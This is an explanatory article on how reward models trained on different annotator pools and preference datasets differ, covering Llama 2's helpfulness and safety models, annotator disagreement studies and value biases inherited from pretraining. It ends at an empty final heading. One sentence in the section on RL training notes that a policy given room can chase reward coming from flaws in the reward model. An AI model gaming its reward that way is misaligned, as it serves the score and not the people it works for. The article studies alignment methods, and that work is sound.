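# Reward models trained on separate preference datasets: how their learned values differ and what happens when one system uses them interchangeably

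## What is a reward model, and why would one system use several?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train the reward model to predict those choices. They then use its scores to choose among a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

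Annotators differ in what they like, so reward models trained on their choices can differ too. In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that they want to leave a steady job and put their savings into a café, pastes in a budget and asks for an opinion. The chatbot could reply frankly, warning that the rent will use up the savings within a year and advising against resigning. It could reply gently, praising the user's courage and suggesting another look at the figures. Or it could compromise by praising the preparation, pointing out the rent problem and proposing a trial stall at a weekend market. Two reward models score all three replies, one trained on the choices of annotators who value frankness and the other on the choices of annotators who value tact.

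| Reply | Frankness-trained model | Tact-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Compromise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gentle | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The scores are also invented. Both reward models work, since each predicts its own annotators' preferences well. But a chatbot will tell the user to keep the job if it follows the frankness-trained model, and wish them luck if it follows the tact-trained one.

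A reward model's preference dataset is the set of prompts, answers and labels used to train it. The dataset's "annotator pool" refers to both the people who labelled it and how the developer recruited and instructed them.

### From labels to scores

The usual formula goes back to work on paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) recounts. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

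P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the answers, and r is the reward model's score. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), rises from 0 to 1 as the score difference z increases, and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The frankness-trained model scores the frank reply 2.0 higher than the gentle one. Since sigmoid(2.0) is about 0.88, it predicts that about 88 out of 100 annotators like those who labeled its training data would choose the frank reply. The tact-trained model scores the frank reply 2.0 lower than the gentle one, so it predicts that about 12 out of 100 of its own annotators would choose the frank reply.

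Only the differences between a reward model's scores affect its predictions, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each model's zero point is therefore arbitrary. Both models give the compromise reply 1.5, but this does not mean that both annotator pools like it equally.

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model (the base model) and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training then lowers the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each labelled pair. With the scores above, the frankness-trained model's loss is 0.13 on a label that favours the frank reply and 2.13 on one that favours the gentle reply. Training on many labels of the second kind would close the gap between the two scores and eventually reverse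 it. If a developer pooled equal numbers of labels from the two groups, about half would favour each reply, and the best-fitting difference would be zero, which matches neither group's preference.

Developers may also remove some disagreement from the data before training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public NVIDIA dataset, the developers kept the three most similar annotations for each item, averaged and rounded them, and dropped items whose average was near zero. Agreement among the raw labels was 0.489, which they call moderate. The filter gives the reward model a cleaner signal but removes some of the evidence that the annotators disagreed. *The History and Risks* adds that developers sometimes calibrate labels across annotators and do not always document how.

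### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, called the policy, writes answers and receives their scores as rewards. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one gives it more room to chase reward, including reward that comes from flaws in the reward model.

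Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only pairs of answers with a winner and a loser, which either human labels or a reward model can determine. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes an online version in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model's scores decide which answer in a pair wins. Training then makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, measured against a frozen reference model. The loss doesn't depend on the size of the score gap, so a lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 5. Replacing one reward model with another therefore changes a training pair only when the new model reverses the order of the two answers, and training then favors the answer it would otherwise have made less probable relative to the other.

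In best-of-n sampling, which is simpler, the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the three café replies are the candidates, the user gets the frank reply or the gentle one depending on which reward model scores them. Putting the old reward model back restores the old behaviour at once, whereas the effects of training stay in the policy's weights.

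RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert describes current recipes as a mixture of instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference scores matter most for tasks without checkable answers, such as giving advice about a café.

### What can differ between two datasets

Two preference datasets are non-overlapping if they share no labelled items. We can't infer much from that alone, because the datasets may also differ in who made the choices, what prompts those people saw and what instructions they followed.

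Public datasets often differ in all of these at once. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses two of them. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from a language model and then pick the less harmful of two. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains human-written answers to Reddit posts in 18 areas, such as anthropology and legal advice. The Reddit users received no labelling instructions. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other comment but has more upvotes. The same paper lists a dataset with labels from votes and accepted answers on Stack Exchange, and another labelled by GPT-4 instead of people.

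Suppose a reward model trained on the Anthropic data and one trained on the Reddit data ranked the café replies in opposite orders. The reason may be that Reddit voters are blunter than crowdworkers. But the Reddit voters may also have voted on legal questions, where bluntness is useful, while the crowdworkers worked mainly on provocative prompts. Or the instruction to pick the less harmful reply may have favoured gentle wording regardless of who applied it. To attribute the difference to the people, a researcher needs both groups to label prompts from the same source under the same instructions.

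### How a system comes to hold several

Some developers split the data by aim, collecting one set of labels for helpfulness and another for safety. Others cannot pool their data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) studies a set-up in which each group keeps its preference data private and runs its own reward model. A central server sends the policy's answers to every group and combines the scores they return. In the experiments, the groups are countries and the preferences come from opinion surveys, so the paper shows how such a system could work more than how any company's system works now.

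A system can also go through several reward models over time as newer ones replace older ones. Meta collected labels for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches, added annotators as it went, and scored new answers with the best reward model it had at the time. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical paper, also reports that different annotation platforms and vendors led to "markedly different downstream model performance". That finding concerns example answers for instruction tuning, so it gives a reason to suspect that a new supplier of preference labels would matter too, but doesn't test this. Lambert notes that teams that cannot afford their own labels often use an existing reward model, and they can exchange it whenever a better one appears.

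Calling N reward models on every pair also takes N times as much compute as calling one, so Wu and Lu train a router, which picks one reward model for each pair. They also want to use the models' different strengths. On one benchmark, the reward model with the best overall score does worse than the runner-up on factual questions. In the first stage of training, the router is trained to identify which reward models match the preferences recorded in an existing dataset, so the preferences of whoever labelled that dataset are the standard for choosing a model.

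A developer who switches reward models for any of these reasons relies on them being close substitutes. But *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found wide differences even among reward models with similar training.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Llama 2 remains the best-known documented case of a policy with two reward models behind it. Meta's researchers had seen that helpfulness and safety sometimes pull apart, as when a user asks for instructions for making a bomb, and they expected a single reward model to struggle with both. They trained one for each and joined them by a rule during reinforcement learning:

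- If the prompt carries a safety tag, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the safety score is the reward.
- In all other cases the helpfulness score is the reward.

Meta then converted the result back from the 0-to-1 scale, standardised it and subtracted the KL penalty.

The paper gives two answers on which the reward models disagree. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes operate scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. A refusal to help someone cheat car buyers scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Meta uses these examples to illustrate the tension between the two goals, but they also show how much the reward under the rule depends on the safety tag. If the prompt has the tag, the Ponzi answer's reward is 0.21. Without the tag, it is 0.98, because the answer's safety score is above the threshold. The refusal's reward drops from 0.95 to 0.20 if the tag is missing.

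On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe answers, so much depends on the prompt tags. The rule also switches abruptly from one reward model to the other at the threshold. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 keeps that score as its reward, while another answer with a safety score of 0.16 gets its reward from the helpfulness model. Training treats the two rewards as if they were on the same scale.

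The two datasets used different instructions and different prompts. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and then chose the safest answer. Meta also left out every safety example in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so part of the safety standard came from Meta's filter and not from the annotators.

The Llama 2 paper describes only one pool of annotators, whom Meta selected partly for agreement with its own staff. On one entrance test, candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. The helpfulness model was also trained on some of Meta's safety data, and about a tenth of the safety model's training data was helpfulness data. Because roughly the same people labeled both datasets, with different prompts and instructions, Llama 2 is not evidence of what happens when two annotator pools hold different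 values.

It does show that one reward model can be a poor stand-in for another even under those mild conditions. Where annotators had called one answer "significantly better", the two reward models picked the annotators' choice at these rates:

| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety | 89.9% | 94.3% |

The safety model scores 16 points lower than the helpfulness model on helpfulness, and the helpfulness model scores about 4 points lower than the safety model on safety. The second gap may be smaller partly because the helpfulness model's training mix included safety data. Across all pairs, including those the annotators found hard to tell apart, the gaps shrink to 7 points and less than 2.

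### Ensembles and swapping

*Llama 2 follow-up*, a commentary in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls Meta's two reward models an ensemble and notes that problems arise when one score is high and the other low. In an ensemble, every reward model scores every answer and a formula, the aggregation rule, merges the scores into one, as in the federated system of Srewa and colleagues. In swapping, one reward model stands in for the rest, whether at random, by a rule (as in Wu and Lu's router) or because a newer version has replaced an older one. Meta's system is only loosely an ensemble because it combines features of both. The safety score always helps determine which model's score is used, but the reward comes from one model at a time.

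The same two reward models can produce different behaviour depending on whether a system averages their scores or picks one model at random. In the café example, suppose the system chooses the best of three replies. If it averages the scores, the frank and gentle replies get 1.0 each and the compromise gets 1.5, so every user receives the compromise. If it picks a reward model by coin toss, half its users receive the frank reply, half receive the gentle one, and none receive the compromise.

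The mean also has a weakness: if one reward model's scores spread twice as widely as the other's, that model will dominate the result for no good reason. But an ensemble still leaves a record of the disagreement, because it computes every model's score for each answer. A system that calls only one reward model per answer never produces the other score, so its developer can run it for months without seeing that the two scores would have led to different choices.

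## How much do groups of annotators disagree?

Counting how often two groups of annotators disagree requires both groups to label the same answers. In MultiPref, a public preference dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened subject experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used these labels to measure how much the result depends on whom the developer hired.

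Each pool had only two people, so there was often no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of the pairs, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group do not vary. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. A pool could choose either answer or call a tie. Jha ran the same comparison on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, where both its creators and recruited experts had voted on some of the answers.

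| Dataset | Pools compared | Items | Different label | Opposite winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Authors and experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

The "different label" rates are higher than the "opposite winner" rates because they also include items where one pool picked a winner and the other marked a tie.

Jha calls 9.2 percent a floor, since people tend to be unanimous on the easier items. But the rate for all of MultiPref depends heavily on how the researcher handles split pools. The pools pick opposite winners on 2.5 percent of pairs if every split counts as a tie, and on 29.8 percent if splits go to answer A wherever possible.

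### Why the leaderboard did not move

Jha also ranked the six models in each dataset by how often their answers won. Expert and crowd labels gave the same order on MultiPref, and the two pools also gave the same order on MT-Bench.

Averaging explains part of this, because each MultiPref model appears in about 3,500 comparisons and reversals in its favour mostly cancel reversals against it. Switching pools moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbours on the leaderboard trade places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while most of the gaps were 2.5 points or more and the largest was 11.1. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38 percent chance of swapping, but they kept their order.

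When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed rank in 28 percent of the samples. For ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the estimated probability of a rank change is 86 percent, and for twenty it is close to 100 percent. These estimates assume that the models' shifts are independent and roughly normal, and six models are too few to really confirm that.

Even if the leaderboard stayed the same when the annotators changed, reward models trained on their labels could differ, because reward models learn from individual labelled pairs and not from win rates. Suppose all six models write frank and gentle replies in equal proportions, the experts always prefer the frank ones, and the crowdworkers always prefer the gentle ones. Switching pools then reverses the winner of every frank–gentle pair, yet each model wins as often as before. A reward model trained on the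 experts' labels would learn to reward frankness, while one trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to penalise it. Reversals that consistently favour one kind of answer do more damage than random ones, which partly cancel out in training as they do on a leaderboard.

Jha presents the effect on reward models as a conjecture and didn't train any. Jha did test three LLM judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. On the items where a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, all three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suspects that the judges' training relied on crowdworkers' preferences, but couldn't check.

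### How often people disagree with themselves

Groups of annotators would disagree somewhat even if everyone wanted the same things, because people do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They repeated their choice 74 percent of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better."

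*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that on complex tasks, about a third of people's judgements changed when the two answers were swapped. It also cites two older datasets in which annotators agreed with each other 66 and 63 percent of the time. Those rates are close to the rate at which the ten people agreed with themselves, though the tasks were different.

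A rough calculation, with invented assumptions, shows how much of Jha's result such wavering could produce. Suppose everyone in both pools prefers the same answer but picks it only 80 percent of the time. Someone asked twice would then give the same answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, as in the retest. Two members of a pool would both pick the preferred answer with probability 0.64 and both pick the other with probability 0.04. Among items where each pool is unanimous, the share with opposite winners would be

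(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / (0.64 + 0.04)² ≈ 11 percent

Jha found 9.2 percent. The calculation ignores ties, treats all items as equally hard and takes its 80 percent from ten people doing a different task, so it does not show that experts and crowdworkers want the same things. But it does mean that the 9.2 percent alone is not enough to show that their preferences differ. To show that, a researcher would also have to compare one pair of crowdworkers with another, and MultiPref has only two crowdworkers for each item.

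Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency on a larger scale. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers in their own conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. They paired similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 20 percent of the PRISM pairs and 36 percent of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

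Neither figure is a clean measure of annotator inconsistency. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and giving different scores to different answers is not inconsistent. The rate was 55 percent in the same paper's robustness check, which used a much larger set of PRISM pairs. The PluriHarms ratings cover only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs, the two prompts differed in how harmful they were.

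The three remaining PluriHarms pairs are a better test because each makes the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", scores from people who had no real preference to report. They selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how often this happens.

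Removing inconsistent annotators can change the values in the data. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The paper's main text reports that removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, on 18.6 percent of prompts. In an appendix simulation with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

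The measure of consistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who sees a large difference between a mild privacy question and a serious one will look less consistent. A developer who filters annotators by this measure may lose those who are lenient or draw fine distinctions, along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

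### What causes a disagreement

Two annotators might disagree about the café replies for several reasons. One may have skimmed the frank reply and missed the warning about the rent. The instructions may have asked for the more "helpful" reply without saying whether encouragement counts as help. One annotator may think the user wants the budget checked, while the other thinks the user has already decided and wants support. Or both may have understood the task the same way but disagree about whether a chatbot should talk someone out of a risk that is theirs to take.

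Annotators differ in values only in the last case, but the labels look the same in all four. Quality control catches errors, and better instructions or fuller prompts can settle what the task is, but none of these will make people agree about how much a chatbot should interfere. Asking people to label items twice doesn't separate the causes because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent.

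Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, made an early attempt to sort real disagreements by cause. They obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that HelpSteer2's developers had dropped for high disagreement. Setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators preferred opposite answers on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes from a list of ten, allowing more than one per pair. Six of the ten were:

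| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. But many of those preferences concern length and layout, which have little to do with honesty, caution or freedom. The last row is closer to those values, but it also shows how much the prompts matter, because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which invite refusals. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking annotators to explain their choices.

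A newer method infers each annotator's rules from their labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied it to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot replies in the same 350 conversations. They listed concepts such as "false factual claims" and "the model changes the subject", and a language model marked which ones appeared in each conversation. An algorithm then searched for short rules that predicted an annotator's labels, such as "a reply is unsafe if both of those concepts are present". Comparing these rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels shows where the annotator differs from the experts. In a test with two artificial annotators, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, the method identified this difference.

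Some human annotators made a clear error by calling a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these objections to unclear guidelines, which did not cover such cases.

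Oesterling and colleagues also compared demographic groups and treated the differences as differences in values. For example, when a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older annotators to call the reply unsafe. But elsewhere they attribute disagreement about changing the subject to unclear guidelines. They acknowledge that the boundary between differing values and unclear guidelines is blurry, and that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

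In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric, after practising with it together for 90 minutes. Yet only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the replies. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving psychosis, suicide and self-harm.

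Much of this disagreement was in one direction, which random variation would not produce. On whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 96 percent of the replies that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said a high mark required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

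Jafari and colleagues see this as a disagreement about values. Another interpretation is that the two psychiatrists read the word "boundaries" differently, and a stricter rubric might have brought their scores together. But the rubric would have done this by choosing one of the two standards, so the developer would have settled the question of values when writing the instructions. The study shows that trained people can disagree in this way, but with only three raters it can't show how common such disagreement is between whole pools of annotators.

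### What majority labels hide

Developers usually reduce several labels to one by majority vote, so a pair on which annotators split three to one looks the same as one on which all four agreed. Oesterling and colleagues found that, for most demographic groups in DICES, rules could identify replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a model on the majority labels would leave out those objections. The next section describes models that other researchers fine-tuned on separate groups' ratings.

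Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score contested pairs, where annotators have strong preferences in opposite directions. They trained several reward models on top of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, including one that predicts average helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. That model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when the pair was contested. The average difference was 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie, so the model's scores could reflect some uncertainty, but it scored contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

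They then checked whether standard reward models trained on majority labels tend to give contested pairs smaller score differences than other pairs, in which case a small difference could serve as a warning that people disagree. On a measure of how well score differences separate the two groups, where guessing scores 0.5, the result was slightly worse than guessing, at 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2.

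On MultiPref, training on every individual label made the reward model less confident on all kinds of pairs, so its confidence still did not distinguish the contested ones. Its average confidence in its own choice fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where most saw a tie. In theory, an even split of labels should pull a pair's score difference towards zero. But each pair has only a few labels, so the reward model probably relies on features that many pairs share, such as length.

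Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread of scores for each answer. It predicted preferences with no loss of accuracy, but its score of 0.62 on MultiPref still makes it a weak detector.

For a system that swaps reward models, this means that a confident score from the one in use is no sign that people agree.

### Why most datasets cannot answer the question

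Disagreement between pools of annotators can be measured only if people from both pools label the same items and the dataset records who gave each label. Jha tried two other well-known datasets but could use neither. In PRISM, each participant rates their own conversations, so no two people rate the same item. Researchers can use PRISM to check whether someone contradicts themselves, but not whether two people disagree about an answer. The standard release of HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

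More datasets now offer several labels per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, and turns the labels for each pair into a proportion. A proportion can show that annotators split 60 to 40, but not whether they split along group lines. DICES records annotators' backgrounds along with their labels, but its annotators judged whether single replies were safe instead of choosing between two answers.

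Disagreement is harder to measure when developers collect preference datasets separately, because datasets that don't overlap have no shared items on which to count reversals. Unless someone adds shared items, for instance by having both groups of annotators label a small common set, researchers can only compare the reward models trained on each dataset.

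## Do different annotators produce reward models with different values?

Two reward models can rank the café replies in opposite orders because their annotators wanted different things, and Jha's experts and crowdworkers did sometimes choose opposite winners. But a reward model's scores also depend on its base model, randomness in training and the wording of the answers, any of which can change a ranking even when the annotators stay the same.

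### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that annotators matter in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, drawn at random from a shared set of 1,761. The answers came from a language model without safety filters, so some were offensive. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (defined in the instructions as identifying and considering the user's emotions).

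Since all participants worked from the same prompts and definitions, differences between groups are easier to attribute to the participants themselves. With other traits held constant, men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants. Ratings did not differ significantly between Germany and the United States on any of the five qualities.

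Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. In each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the copies' answers. The table gives the average score for the first group's copies minus the average for the second's, in hundredths of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

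| Groups compared | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | +4.9 |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | +4.6 |
| Women and men | Toxicity | −3.5 |

These differences vary in size relative to the overall effect of training. Fine-tuning on all annotators' ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 8.3 points, and the gap between liberals and conservatives is more than half that. Fine-tuning on all annotators' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the gap between women and men.

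In all three comparisons, the models trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Harshness alone would not explain this, because DPO, the training method, uses only the order of two answers, and lowering every rating by a point doesn't change that order. The stricter groups presumably also ordered some answers differently, or gave different ratings to answers that the more lenient groups rated equally.

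The study used DPO, which trains the policy directly on the ratings, so it had no separate reward model. The results show that a group's ratings can change how a chatbot behaves. A reward model trained on the same ratings would probably change too.

Raters also disagreed considerably within each group. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group. A different sample of women might therefore have produced a noticeably different model. The statistical tests do not rule this out, because they pool results over seven language models that, in each comparison, all learned from the same two sets of ratings. The agreement among the models shows that the effect does not depend on one language model, but it is weaker evidence that the effect would recur with new raters. The sample included 138 Black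 participants, who rated five answers each and so covered at most 690 of the 1,761 answers. The two groups' training sets therefore overlapped only partly. A useful control would have been to fine-tune models on two random halves of the same group and measure how much they differed.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85 percent of the time on average. Still, a higher score for emotional awareness means the answer came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. The study is therefore better evidence that the groups' models differ than that one group's model is more emotionally aware.

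How the ratings were processed had a larger effect than whether they came from women or men. When Ali and colleagues replaced the individual toxicity ratings with majority votes, training lowered toxicity by 15.8 points instead of 24.2. When they kept only unanimous items, it fell by 3.9 points. The smaller reductions may be partly due to having less data, because majority voting turns about 5,500 ratings into 1,761 labels and requiring unanimity leaves fewer still. Even so, two developers could ask the same people the same questions, process the ratings differently, and end up with models further apart than those trained on women's and men's ratings.

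### Scoring every one-word answer

Public reward models rarely come with matched groups of annotators, so researchers who want to know why the models differ have to start from their scores. A 2025 study by Christian and colleagues introduced a way to do this called exhaustive token search. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that make up a language model's fixed vocabulary. They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the results. This meant scoring about 128,000 answers for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including emoji and scraps of computer code.

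Because the method tries all the answers, researchers cannot pick the ones that favour their hypothesis. However, the answers are very short, and a reward model's score for the word "honesty" is weak evidence of how it would score a frank paragraph about someone's café. The researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar patterns, but these sequences were still much shorter than ordinary chatbot answers.

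Ten reward models that placed high on RewardBench, a public benchmark, ranked the tokens very differently when tested with this method. The choice of base model accounted for about 27 percent of the variance in how far apart their rankings were.

The other 73 percent cannot be attributed to annotators, because the ten reward models also differ in developer, training data, training method and size. The 27 percent may also include some effect of size, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and all six Llama-based models have 8 billion or fewer.

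The same study also found that several words for groups of people, such as "Jews" and "homosexuals", received very low scores. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is responsible. If annotators consistently reject answers that insult a group, a reward model may learn to penalise the group's name along with the insult. It would then have learned something none of the annotators intended, even though their labels accurately recorded what they wanted.

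### One dataset, two base models

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "love", while the one built on Llama favored variations of "freedom". Since the labels were the same, different annotators can't explain this contrast.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the contrast was general. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "love", "family" and "friendship"). Ten leading reward models scored the words as answers to 54 phrasings of a question about the best or worst thing in the world. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did,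 and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect the words' meaning and not just their familiarity.

The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion (relationship) words and no agency (achievement) words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. "Freedom against love" therefore exaggerates a difference of emphasis, since the Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words at the top.

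Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed as expected, and the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction. A reward model that ranks "loyalty" high as both the best and the worst thing may simply give that word high scores whatever the question.

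To find where the contrast began, Christian and colleagues examined the language models from which the reward models were built. They compared the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The contrast was already present in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

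They also expressed the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward model. The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

policy(y | x) = start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where start is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(policy(y | x) / start(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

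The formula works for almost any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. If Gemma is the starting model and Llama is the policy, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

In practice, the logarithm produces huge values for tokens that neither model would ever use. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models, p for the first and q for the second:

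½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If a word's probability rises from 0.1 in the first model to 0.5 in the second, its score is 0.3 × log 5, or about 0.48. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger logarithm, 6.9, but its score is practically zero. To test the formula, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the formula picked out those words.

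For the step from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting token. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The contrast is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one small model. It also means that a reward model already has biases before it is trained on any labels.

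### How much can preference data change?

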